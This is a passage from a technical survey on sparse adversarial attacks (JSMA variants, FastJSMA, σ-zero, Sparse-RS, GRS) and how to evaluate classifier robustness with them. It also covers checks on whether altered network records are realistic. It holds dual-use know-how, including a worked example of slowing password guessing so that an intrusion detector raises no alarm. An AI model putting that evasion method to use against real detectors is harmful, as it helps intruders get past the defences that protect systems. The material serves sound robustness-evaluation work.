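Most of the queries in the middle column come from the software implementation rather than from JSMA itself. Carlini and Wagner made the CleverHans version 50 times faster without reducing its accuracy, which also suggests that early timings overstated how much computation the method needs.

The figure of 49 queries applies to successful attacks. With the original settings, a failed attack runs for all 56 steps and takes 169 queries. Most attacks on a robust model fail, so an evaluator should plan for the higher figure. If any wrong label counts as an error, the evaluator may also have to try all nine wrong digits. Wiyatno and Xu avoided this with a non-targeted version that lowers the output for the correct class. It took one or two more steps than a targeted attack on the easiest wrong class.

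JSMA needs even less computation if it uses probabilities instead of logits. Because the probabilities sum to 1, any increase in the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount, so bᵢ = −aᵢ and one backward pass is enough. The score of a pair becomes (aₚ + a_q)², and the best pair is the two features with the largest values of a, which the program can find by scanning the list once instead of searching over pairs.

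The evidence is mixed on whether the attack works better with softmax probabilities or logits. Papernot and colleagues preferred logits because the softmax produces extreme derivatives. Wiyatno and Xu found that, for the easiest wrong digit, the attack changed 17.9 pixels on average with probabilities and 52.0 with logits. Carlini and Wagner found the reverse on CIFAR-10 with random targets, where the attack made 110 changes with probabilities and 58 with logits.

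Gradient masking is a bigger risk when the attack uses probabilities than when it uses logits. Defensive distillation pushes the softmax outputs so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients vanish. Wiyatno and Xu's attack on this defense succeeded on 0.1% of digits using probabilities and on 100% using logits, whereas Carlini and Wagner had reported that both versions failed. An evaluator can run the probability version first, because it takes less compute, and then run the logit version on the inputs where it fails.

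### Searching fewer pairs

*ADVERSARIAL-PLAYGROUND* (Norton and Qi, 2017) keeps the logic of the pair search but requires one feature in each pair to be among the k with the strongest effect on the target. This reduces the number of pairs from about M²/2 to at most M × k, where M is the number of features.

They tested the change on 10,000 digits. When the attack could change 15% of the pixels, standard JSMA succeeded on 82.4% and took 0.745 seconds per image. With k set to 15% of the features, the restricted version succeeded on 81.6% and took 0.473 seconds. The gap in success rate was larger when the attack could change only 10% of the pixels, with the restricted version succeeding on 61.3% and standard JSMA on 65.8%.

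The restricted search probably accounts for only part of the speedup. Raising k from 10% to 30% of the features tripled the number of pairs but barely changed the running time, and Norton and Qi suggest that the search no longer took up most of that time. With k at 20% or more, the restricted version usually succeeded more often than the full search, which they attribute to differences between the two programs. If k is a fixed percentage of the features, the computation still grows with the square of the input size. For ImageNet, k would have to be a small fixed number, which they did not test. Newer sparse attacks such as σ-zero do not search over pairs.

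### Weighting the other classes

JSMA adds up the changes in all the other logits as if they mattered equally. Carlini and Wagner point out that this can make JSMA reject useful changes. For example, it won't make a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if the change also raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class may have almost no chance of being predicted.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, corrected this by weighting each of the other logits by its class's current probability. They derived the weights from the rate at which the logarithm of the target's probability changes:

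∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σ_{k≠t} Fₖ ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ

Here F is a class's probability. Weighted JSMA uses the last sum in place of bᵢ. Suppose the current class has a probability of 0.5, the target 0.49, one other class 0.01 and the rest 0. Standard JSMA can change features to lower classes whose probability is already zero, while weighted JSMA concentrates on lowering the current class. Another variant, Taylor JSMA, also multiplies each rate by how much the feature can still increase.

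Combey and colleagues allowed all three attacks the same 56 steps. On test images that the networks had classified correctly, they found:

| Attack | Success, digits | Features changed | Success, CIFAR-10 | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

JSMA succeeded 87.3% of the time on digits, compared with 97.1% in the original paper. The newer paper attributes the difference to its more accurate network. On a less accurate network, JSMA succeeded 96.7% of the time.

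The weighting adds only a few multiplications to each step, and two backward passes are still enough because the program can treat the weights as constants. Attacking 1,000 digits one at a time took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with weighted JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA, mainly because the improved attacks needed fewer steps. Processing the images in one batch saved far more time, cutting the total to about 250 seconds with each attack.

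The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changes fewer features than Taylor JSMA but can take much longer. On 1,000 traffic-sign images, with any wrong label counting as success, it succeeded on 97.8%, changed 13.6 features on average and took about 72 hours. Taylor JSMA succeeded on 96.9%, changed 15.9 features on average and took 11 minutes. Carlini and Wagner had measured a smaller gap, with their attack running 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA, so the difference in speed depends heavily on the code and the task.

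On a two-class detector, such as an intrusion detector that outputs only "benign" or "malicious", weighted JSMA selects the same features as standard JSMA, so the weighting has no benefit. There is only one other class, and its weight multiplies every feature's score by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### FastJSMA

*FastJSMA*, which Gao, Xu and colleagues presented at the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025, replaces both the Jacobian and the pair search. The attack is non-targeted and uses two gradients. The suppression gradient lowers the output for the current class and can raise the output for one likely alternative. The excitation gradient lowers the output for the current class and raises those for all the others together. FastJSMA divides each gradient by its average size, multiplies the suppression gradient by the number of classes, adds the two and changes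 the pixels with the highest totals. It tries several alternative classes and stops at the first that causes an error.

Gao and colleagues tested the attacks on ResNets, a common type of image classifier. Each attack could change 8 pixels (about 0.8%) in a CIFAR image or 196 (about 0.4%) in an ImageNet image.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Time per image (microseconds) | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
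| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 | 1.42 |
| | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 | 1.53 |
| | JSMA, non-targeted | 43.79% | 11,769 | 1.57 |
| | Weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random pixels | 15.31% | 3 | 1.44 |
| | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 | 1.75 |
| | JSMA, non-targeted | 43.87% | 61,166 | 1.55 |
| | Weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 | 1.24 |
| ImageNet | Random pixels | 2.97% | 8 | 7.78 |
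| | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 | 9.19 |

FastJSMA matched standard JSMA's success rate and was 35 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100. The other two versions ran out of memory on ImageNet. The graphics card had 24 GB, while a full table of pair scores for images of that size would take about 91 GB.

Much of FastJSMA's speed advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from comparing it with inefficient code. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images are the same size, so the pair search is equally large for both, yet standard JSMA took five times as long on CIFAR-100. The main difference is that CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10. If the time grows linearly with the number of classes, each class adds about 550 microseconds and everything else takes about 6,300. Computing two gradients instead of 100 would then reduce JSMA's time from 61,166 to roughly 7,400 microseconds, which would make FastJSMA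 about 10 times faster rather than 81.

Weighted JSMA remained the stronger attack. Its success rate was 7.6 percentage points higher than FastJSMA's on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 points higher on CIFAR-100, and it made smaller changes under the ℓ2 norm. An evaluator who relied on FastJSMA would report higher robust accuracy for the same network and pixel limit.

FastJSMA's formula adds two quantities that JSMA multiplies, and it drops the sign conditions, though Gao and colleagues call the two formulas mathematically equivalent. FastJSMA also can't force a chosen label, but this doesn't matter for a two-class detector, which has only one wrong label. The scaling gives the suppression gradient ten times the weight of the excitation gradient on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times on ImageNet, where the excitation gradient can hardly affect the choice of pixels. On CIFAR-10, both gradients contributed. The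 attack succeeded on 35.75% of images using only the suppression gradient and on 30.66% using only the excitation gradient.

FastJSMA also seems to skip most of JSMA's gradient recomputation. When Gao and colleagues raised the limit from 2 pixels to 50, success rose from 26.0% to 69.5%, but the time per image rose only from 318 to 411 microseconds. An attack that computed new gradients after each pixel would have slowed down far more, so FastJSMA probably chooses most of its pixels from the same gradients. This works on ordinary networks, the only kind Gao's team tested. It may not work on networks trained to resist sparse attacks, since Zhong and colleagues found that one-step sparse attacks can miss nearly all the adversarial examples for such networks. Before trusting a low FastJSMA success rate on one of these networks, an evaluator should run weighted JSMA, which recomputes its gradients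 at every step, on a sample of the same inputs.

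## Using newer sparse attacks

A step of a modern sparse attack needs no more passes through the model than a step of PGD. σ-zero, published in 2025, makes one forward and one backward pass per step. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist dense attacks, it typically caused an error by changing 11 of an image's 3,072 values, in 0.73 seconds. Sparse attacks still tend to need many steps. On networks trained against sparse attacks, σ-zero also misses most of the errors that a random search finds.

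### Why the count is hard to minimise

The ℓ0 norm counts how many features change, so changing a feature by 0.001 counts as much as changing it by 1. This count is constant except where a feature's change is exactly zero, so it gives an attack no useful gradient.

On a linear two-class model, the attacker can simply change the most influential features until the label flips. In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on the others, so the best pair may not include the best single feature. An attacker who tried every set of 11 values in a CIFAR-10 image would have to test about 6 × 10³⁰ sets.

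Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard point out in *SparseFool* (2018) that finding the smallest set of changes that fools a model is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Practical attacks instead find a small set that may not be the smallest. Verifiers, which try to prove that no small set exists, involve the same combinatorial problem. *FocusBranch* (2026) tackles it by repeatedly splitting the possible sets of changed pixels into smaller groups.

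### Earlier ways around the problem

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack (2016) solves a series of ℓ2 problems instead of directly minimising the number of changed pixels. It finds a small dense change that causes an error, then restores the pixel that contributes least and keeps it fixed. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails. Each round is a full optimisation, so the attack is slow.

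The one-pixel attack (2017) uses an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate pixels and colours, combines them and retains the ones that most lower the model's confidence in the correct class. It needs no gradients, but it runs the model many times.

SparseFool replaces the count with the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to favour a few large changes. It uses a fast ℓ2 attack to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, and treats the boundary there as flat. It then changes the value with the most influence until the image reaches this flat boundary. If the value reaches the end of its permitted range first, the attack moves on to the next value. If the label hasn't changed when the image reaches the flat boundary, because the real boundary is curved, the attack repeats these steps from the new point.

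The range check matters much more for sparse attacks than for dense ones, because each change is large. Modas and colleagues tried a simpler ℓ1 attack that did not keep pixel values within the valid range. It fooled an ImageNet network on almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels, but clipping the results to that range cut its success rate to 13%.

They also timed three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. SparseFool took 0.34 seconds per image and changed a median of 1.07% of the pixels, while JSMA took 6.28 seconds and changed 2.25%. The one-pixel attack changed only 0.15%, or one or two pixels, but took 102.7 seconds. On ImageNet, SparseFool took 5 to 10 seconds, and they considered the other two attacks too slow to run.

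Sparse-RS (2020) is a random search that changes a fixed number of pixels. At each step, it swaps some of them for others chosen at random, gives the new ones random extreme colours, and keeps the swap only if the loss moves in the attacker's favour. Each step takes one forward pass. The evaluator has to choose the number of pixels in advance, so finding the smallest number that works requires repeated runs. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that this took several hours on CIFAR-10 and several days on ImageNet.

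Two other attacks work with several norms, including ℓ0. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) takes gradient steps, tightening its limit on the size of the change after each success and loosening it after each failure. The Brendel and Bethge attack (BB) can start from a very different image that the model already gets wrong and follow the decision boundary towards the original. BB finds small changes, but each step requires a slow calculation outside the model.

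### How σ-zero works

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth formula whose gradient an attack can follow. For a change δ to an input with d values, the substitute is

ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.909, a change of 0.01 adds 0.091, and an unchanged value adds nothing. The two perturbations that silenced the password detector changed 4 values and 1 value, and their sums are 3.64 and 0.98. The sum rises fastest for changes of about 0.02 and more than a thousand times more slowly at 0.5, so minimising it mostly removes changes that are already small.

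The attack minimises this sum, divided by d, plus a loss:

L = max(f_y − max_{k≠y} f_k, 0) + 1 if the label is still correct, and L = 0 otherwise.

Here f_y is the logit of the correct class and the inner maximum is the highest logit among the others. The substitute divided by d never exceeds 1, while the loss is at least 1 until the attack succeeds, so any success scores better than any failure. Once the label flips, the loss and its gradient are zero, and the attack works only on reducing the number of changes. σ-zero therefore doesn't have to search for a constant to balance the two aims, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does separately for each input.

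The smooth formula leaves many tiny changes that still count, so σ-zero sets every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises after a success and falls after a failure.

Each step proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Move against the gradient by the step size η, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, and clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
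3. Set changes smaller than τ to zero.
4. Raise τ by 0.01η if the model now errs, and lower it by the same amount if it doesn't.
5. Save the result if it causes an error with fewer changes than the best so far.

On the password detector, the first three steps give:

| Step | Change to the record | Detector's score | Alarm | Features changed | New τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.6, −0.5, 0, 0) | −2.9 | No | 2 | 0.31 |
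| 2 | (0, +0.5, 0, 0) | 1.5 | Yes | 1 | 0.30 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0) | −1.9 | No | 1 | 0.31 |

The first step produces the same record as JSMA did when it could only lower features. JSMA would stop there, but σ-zero continues. It overshoots in the second step, and the third step shows that changing only the share of failed logins is enough. σ-zero sets that feature to 0, although lowering it by 0.2 would be enough, because the objective penalizes large changes of different sizes almost equally.

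Cinà and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see what each contributed. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the full attack changed a median of 32 values. Keeping the threshold fixed made little difference. Leaving the gradient unscaled raised the median to 65, and doing both raised it to 505. Without any threshold, the attack changed more than 3,000 of the 3,072 values, so the sparsity comes from zeroing small changes rather than from the smooth formula alone.

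### What it costs

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks on C1, a CIFAR-10 network trained against dense ℓ∞ attacks. Each attack could take up to 1,000 steps.

| Attack | Median values changed | Success within 24 values | Seconds per image | Queries per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 76.5% | 0.73 | 2,000 | 1.5 GB |
| BB, adversarial start | 16 | 66.0% | 4.68 | 2,010 | 1.6 GB |
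| VFGA | 24 | 51.1% | 0.59 | 780 | 11.7 GB |
| FMN | 26 | 48.9% | 0.59 | 2,000 | 1.3 GB |
| SparseFool | 3,072 | 18.7% | 11.31 | 1,400 | 1.6 GB |

The success rates include the 10% of images that C1 misclassifies without any attack, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. With up to 24 changed values, C1's robust accuracy is 23.5% under σ-zero and 51.1% under FMN. An evaluator who chose FMN to save 0.14 seconds per image would report more than double the robust accuracy found with σ-zero.

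Cinà and colleagues' result for SparseFool probably reflects the code or its settings more than the method. On an undefended network, they recorded a median of 3,072 changed values and a success rate of 57%. Césaire and colleagues ran the original code on a different undefended network and recorded a median of 9 changed values and a success rate of 99%.

σ-zero's 2,000 queries are a thousand times FGSM's two, but the number of steps is a setting. With 100 steps, or 200 queries, σ-zero took 0.08 seconds per image on C1 and changed a median of 16 values. PGD with 100 steps also takes 200 queries, so at this setting sparsity adds nothing to the query count.

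More steps keep lowering the score, though:

| Attack on C1, up to 24 changed values | Query limit | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 200 | 36.4% |
| σ-zero | 2,000 | 23.5% |
| σ-zero | 10,000 | 19.1% |
| Sparse-RS | 2,000 | 27.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 10,000 | 17.1% |

A fiftyfold increase in queries lowered robust accuracy under σ-zero by 17 percentage points. The same increase for PGD lowered accuracy on Mądry and colleagues' digit network by only 4 points. The comparison is rough because the networks and data differ, but it supports the view that sparse searches need more queries to converge. σ-zero is stronger than Sparse-RS at 2,000 queries but weaker at 10,000, so any claim that one sparse attack is stronger than another should include the query limit.

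### Why queries, runtime and memory disagree

In the comparison on C1, the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack (VFGA) used the fewest queries, tied for the shortest runtime and needed by far the most memory. At each step, VFGA uses the gradient to pick one value to raise and one to lower. It tries several random sizes, usually ten, for each change, runs all the resulting images through the model together and keeps the best. A batch of 32 images becomes 640 candidates, which take up much more memory.

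VFGA uses few queries because it stops as soon as it causes an error, whereas σ-zero used all 1,000 steps to look for a smaller change. When Cinà and colleagues let σ-zero stop once it caused an error by changing at most 24 values, it averaged 650 queries and 0.29 seconds, better than VFGA on both measures. On ImageNet, VFGA needed more memory than the graphics card's 40 GB, so it had to run in smaller batches. On one network, VFGA took 33.9 seconds per image, compared with 5.7 for σ-zero.

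Query counts leave out work done outside the model. On another ImageNet network, BB used 2,010 queries and σ-zero used 2,000, but BB took 232 seconds per image and σ-zero took 1.2. Runtime includes this work, but it also depends on the hardware, the batch size and the quality of the code. Query counts are therefore better for comparing algorithms, while runtime and memory are better for deciding whether an evaluation is feasible.

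Researchers also count backward passes differently. Sparse-RS makes only forward passes. Cinà and colleagues count a backward pass as one query, so they allow Sparse-RS two steps for each step of σ-zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which would allow Sparse-RS three steps.

The size of a change also needs a common unit. σ-zero counts changed values, while Sparse-RS counts changed pixels, each of which has three values in a colour image. Césaire and colleagues found that Sparse-RS needed a limit of 10 pixels to succeed on every image they tried on one CIFAR-10 network. With that limit, it changed an average of 29.8 of the 30 values allowed, while VFGA, which also always succeeded, changed an average of 17.0. The two units are equivalent for network records, where each feature is a single number.

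### Networks trained against dense attacks

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, credits C1 with 59.5% robust accuracy under dense ℓ∞ attacks. σ-zero's results on four CIFAR-10 networks show how little of that protection extends to sparse changes:

| Training | Median values changed | Robust accuracy, 24 values | Robust accuracy, 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 0.8% | 0.0% |
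| Against ℓ∞ attacks (C1) | 11 | 23.5% | 4.6% |
| Against ℓ2 attacks | 15 | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Against ℓ1 attacks | 32 | 61.4% | 27.0% |

Training against ℓ∞ attacks roughly doubled the number of values that σ-zero had to change. Modas and colleagues found a similar effect with SparseFool in 2018, when ℓ∞ training raised the median share of changed pixels from 1.27% to 2.44%. They called the improvement slight, since an attacker who can alter 2% of an image still succeeds.

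*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also found that attacks on adversarially trained networks generally had to change more values, and concluded, more favourably, that such training helps particularly against sparse perturbations. The measurements agree, but the conclusions differ over how much protection is enough. The difference between medians of 5 and 11 changed values is substantial if an attacker can alter only five, but hardly matters if the attacker can alter 50.

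A median can also mislead when a network misclassifies many unaltered images, because each of those images counts as needing zero changes. For this reason, the median was 0 under every attack on two ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, regardless of how strong the attack was.

Few evaluators would notice these weaknesses from standard rankings. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state in *Adversarial Frontiers* that available benchmarks do not cover sparse robustness.

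### Networks trained against sparse attacks

*Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced the attack of the same name, usually shortened to sPGD. According to *SegPAR* (2026), sPGD splits the change into the new pixel values and a mask that selects which pixels change. Both parts are continuous during the search, so gradient steps can adjust them, and the attack keeps only the highest-scoring pixels in the mask.

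Two networks trained on sPGD, called sAT and sTRADES, show how badly a gradient attack can overstate robustness. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested them with up to 20 changed pixels (about 2% of the image) and 10,000 steps per attack, alongside a network of the same type trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The figures are robust accuracy:

| Attack | ℓ∞-trained | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
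| σ-zero | 23.3% | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| sPGD, better of two versions | 9.4% | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Sparse-RS | 7.2% | 35.2% | 61.4% |
| GRS | 4.6% | 34.8% | 58.0% |
| sPGD, Sparse-RS and GRS combined | 3.8% | 31.9% | 56.3% |

Models trained on sparse attacks resist them better than models trained on dense attacks. But an evaluator who ran only σ-zero would report 78.4% robust accuracy for sAT, when other attacks show that the true figure is at most 31.9%. Sparse-RS, which does not use gradients, reveals most of this overestimate.

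This is gradient masking again. The paper measured how well the gradient predicted the effect of changing one more pixel. On sAT and sTRADES the correlation was negative, so the pixels the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse choices than the others. On the densely trained networks it was positive but weak, at 0.10 to 0.28, because a linear approximation is inaccurate for a change as large as a full change of colour.

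σ-zero's poor result on the ℓ∞-trained network may have another cause. Its formula counts values, so it has no reason to put three changes into one pixel rather than three. It also looks for the smallest change instead of concentrating on a fixed limit.

An earlier sparse training method gave even less reliable protection. *Sparse-PGD* reports that a network trained on PGD₀, an older sparse version of PGD, classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy with 20 changed pixels ranged from 62.8% to 2.4%, depending on the sparse attack.

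### Sparse attacks from 2026

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, GRS keeps a fixed number of changed pixels and swaps some at each step. It uses the gradient to make promising pixels more likely to be chosen, to drop pixels that seem to contribute little, and to set the colours of new ones. It then runs the model and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved. Until it accepts a swap, it avoids proposing the same pixels again.

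The most important part of GRS is checking the real loss before accepting a swap. When the researchers made GRS accept every swap, the attack weakened, and robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 tests rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attack, which may change 20 pixels and needs 10 helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every swap succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only swaps that improve the loss needs about 300 steps.

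GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, even though the gradient was misleading there, and the paper doesn't explain why. On one ℓ2-trained network, GRS was weaker than sPGD and Sparse-RS combined, leaving 6.4% robust accuracy compared with 4.7%.

GRS reduces the computation needed for a thorough sparse evaluation, but it still requires many queries. With 10,000 steps, it takes up to 20,000 queries per image, compared with up to 50,000 for Sparse-RS and both versions of sPGD. Many images need far fewer because the attack stops at the first error. On one graphics card, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 138 to 166 seconds with GRS and 527 to 699 seconds with the three older attacks. For comparison, Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack's dense attacks took up to 7,566 queries in their ℓ2 tests.

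Other recent work extends sparse attacks to new settings. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses a smooth substitute for the count of changes, as σ-zero does, but can apply it to single values, whole pixels or groups. *SegPAR* attacks models that label every region of an image. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) tests a sparse method on seven tabular datasets. The method tries to change few features and to choose features that belong together.

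*RLGPA* (2026) assumes an attacker who sees only the model's final label. The attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and restores the original pixels in groups, using reinforcement learning to choose the order and size of the groups. The paper justifies sparse attacks by arguing that a real attacker can manipulate only a small part of the input, but this isn't true of every attacker, since one extra burst of network traffic can alter dozens of a detector's features at once.

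## Checking whether altered inputs could exist

An attack can change very few features and still produce an impossible input. *A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* (2020) ran JSMA on network records with 120 features each. The attack changed 2.08 features per record on average, yet 67% of the altered records had an impossible value, such as 0.1 for a feature that can only be 0 or 1. Checking for such values takes domain knowledge but very little computing time.

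### Five checks

An evaluator can run the following checks in order and reject an input as soon as it fails one:

| Check | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Types and ranges | Could each value occur on its own? | 0.1 in a yes-or-no feature |
| Relations | Do the values agree with each other? | A service that the record's protocol doesn't support |
| Existence | Could the attacker produce a real object with these features? | A faster reply from a server the attacker doesn't control |
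| Purpose | Does the object still do what the attacker wants? | Password guessing that has stopped |
| Notice | Would a person or another detector spot it? | A road sign covered in odd colours |

An input that passes the first two checks is valid, and one that also passes the next two is realistic. Checking whether the input would be noticed matters only if discovery would defeat the attacker's purpose. Doing the checks in this order saves work, because a program can check types and relations in millions of records, while checking whether an input serves the attacker's purpose may mean running the attack on a test network.

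### Categories and counts

Many network features are categories, such as a connection's protocol. Software usually turns a category into several features, one for each possible value, with a 1 in the feature that applies and a 0 in the others. With this one-hot encoding, the protocols TCP, UDP and ICMP become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) state formally that every entry must be 0 or 1 and that the entries must add up to 1.

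Changing a single entry always breaks this rule. The entries add up to 1 beforehand, so changing one by d makes the sum 1 + d. A legal switch from TCP to UDP changes the TCP entry from 1 to 0 and the UDP entry from 0 to 1.

Standard JSMA can't switch a one-hot protocol field from TCP to UDP, because it moves every feature it selects in the same direction. If its step θ is positive, it can turn UDP on but can't turn TCP off. Any change it makes to a one-hot category is therefore invalid, however few features it alters.

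Switching protocols legally often requires further changes. Grini and colleagues list the services that go with each protocol, such as SSH remote login with TCP and the clock service NTP with UDP. A record that moves from TCP to UDP may therefore need a new service, which brings the number of changed entries to four, or to six if the connection's status flag must also change. A limit of three changed entries would exclude this legal switch but still allow many illegal changes.

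Relations between numerical features are harder to list. Suppose a record describes 10 packets with a total of 5,000 bytes, including headers. If an attack raises only the byte count, to 50,000, the packets average 5,000 bytes each, but standard Ethernet carries at most 1,500 per packet. If the attack lowers the count to 150, the packets average 15 bytes each, less than the 20 that an IPv4 header takes up. Totals from 200 to 15,000 bytes are consistent with 10 packets, but if the record also lists the average packet size, the attack has to change that too.

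Grini and colleagues list byte and packet counts among the features with such dependencies, but their published filter checks only yes-or-no values, protocols, services and flags. *A Deeper Analysis* searched a table of correlations for numerical relations. This is a reasonable way to find candidates, but a combination that is rare in the data may still be possible.

### From a record back to real traffic

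A record can obey every known rule and still not match any traffic that an attacker could send. Merzouk (2024), in a thesis on attacks against intrusion detectors, notes that the function for computing features from traffic is not invertible, and concludes that attackers cannot turn altered records into practical traffic. This conclusion is too strong, because an attacker can instead change the traffic, recompute the features and check the label. Merzouk considers attacks that generate altered packets the most practical option.

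The password detector shows how a change to real traffic can differ from a change to a record. Suppose 50 logins a minute produced the original record, of which 30 were the intruder's failed guesses and 20 were successful logins by ordinary users. Each login opens one connection, and 100 connections a minute correspond to a connection rate of 1. Lowering only the share of failed logins to 0.4 silenced the alarm. The intruder could try to achieve this in several ways, shown here with session length and data volume held constant:

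| Intruder's action | Failed share | Connection rate | Score | Alarm | Guesses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.5 | Yes | 30 |
| Replace 10 guesses with successful logins | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.3 | No | 20 |
| Keep all guesses and add 25 successful logins | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.2 | Yes | 30 |
| Make only 13 guesses | 0.39 | 0.33 | −0.7 | No | 13 |

Replacing guesses with successful logins produces exactly the sparse record, but this requires a working account, and an intruder who has one may not need to guess passwords. Adding logins also raises the connection rate, which sets off the alarm again. An intruder without an account can guess less often, which changes two features and cuts the number of guesses by more than half.

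*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) requires altered network flows to keep their attack behaviour. An alteration can preserve an attack but make it less effective, for example by slowing password guessing to thirteen guesses a minute, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how much effectiveness the attacker may lose.

### What people notice

Any grid of pixel values within the permitted range is a valid image, so the checks on types and relations rule out very few altered images. If a person will look at the image, the attacker has to consider how visible the alteration is, which the usual norms measure poorly.

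In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed 42 people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants strengthened a change until they could just see it. Each image had 299 × 299 pixels, with three colour values per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

In one comparison, Sen and colleagues changed the red value of 288 pixels in the cat photograph. The median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the pixels were scattered and at 37 when they were around the eyes. If any norm of this family matched perception, people would have noticed both changes at the same strength, because both altered the same number of values.

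Another comparison was between FGSM's dense noise and changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels in the panda photograph. When the median participant noticed the dense noise, it totalled 1,068,581 levels, about 120 times the total for the scattered pixels (8,928). The dense noise averaged only about 4 levels per value, compared with 31 for the scattered pixels. Scattered changes are therefore easier to see than dense noise with the same total change, but harder to see than dense noise with the same change per value.

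A camera sensor can add noise of a few levels in poor light, so a small change spread across many pixels may look like ordinary noise. A single altered pixel may be harder to notice in a large image than in a small one. Many of Sen's participants never noticed a change of 128 levels in one colour of one pixel, but that pixel was one of 89,401. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so a fully saturated pixel takes up a much larger share of the picture.

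In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 people picked the five images closest to an original from up to 20 altered versions. Their choices were consistent with each other but differed from a ranking by the ℓ1 norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that people can barely see a slight rotation, although it can be a large change as measured by such norms. Tilting a camera is enough to produce such an image, even though it changes most of the pixels.

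Sen and colleagues also tested more elaborate measures of image similarity, and none matched human perception. Their participants could look back at the original photograph, which a real inspector often can't do, so people may miss larger changes in practice.

Stickers and printed patches are visible, but they are easier to produce than scattered pixel changes. A patch covering 5% of one of Sen's photographs would change about 4,470 pixels, or 13,410 colour values, but an attacker can print it and stick it to an object. To change 96 scattered pixels in a camera's image of a road sign, the attacker would have to paint dots that line up with the camera's pixel grid, and moving the camera would misalign them. *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, cites work by Kurakin, Brown and others on physical attacks that still succeed after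 rotation and changes of scale. People who see a sticker may also mistake it for graffiti or an advertisement.

Network records have no visual appearance, so Sheatsley and colleagues reject limits on altering them that are based on human perception. The attacker instead has to avoid other detectors and the analysts who read their alerts. A second detector might measure how far a record lies from normal data, and Grosse and colleagues found that JSMA's digit images lay closer to normal data than FGSM's.

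### How many features the attacks changed

Most early studies of attacks on intrusion detectors reported how much of a record had changed and how far accuracy fell. *Adversarial Deep Learning Against Intrusion Detection Classifiers* (Rigaki, 2017) lowered the accuracy of several detectors by 5% to 28%. A 6.25% difference between the original and altered records was enough, which Rigaki took as a sign that the approach could be practical. The 6.25% must refer to JSMA, since FGSM changes nearly every feature. It would mean seven or eight changes in a record with 120 features.

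Wang (2018), in *Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection With Adversaries*, looked at the role of individual features in attacks on NSL-KDD, a public dataset of labelled network records. Looking at individual features is more useful than giving a percentage, because an intruder can easily change some features, such as a message's length by padding it, but has little control over others, such as a server's response time.

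*A Deeper Analysis* used the same dataset and checked the altered records for impossible values. One of its checks counted records in which a category had several values at once, such as a connection that was both Telnet and IRC:

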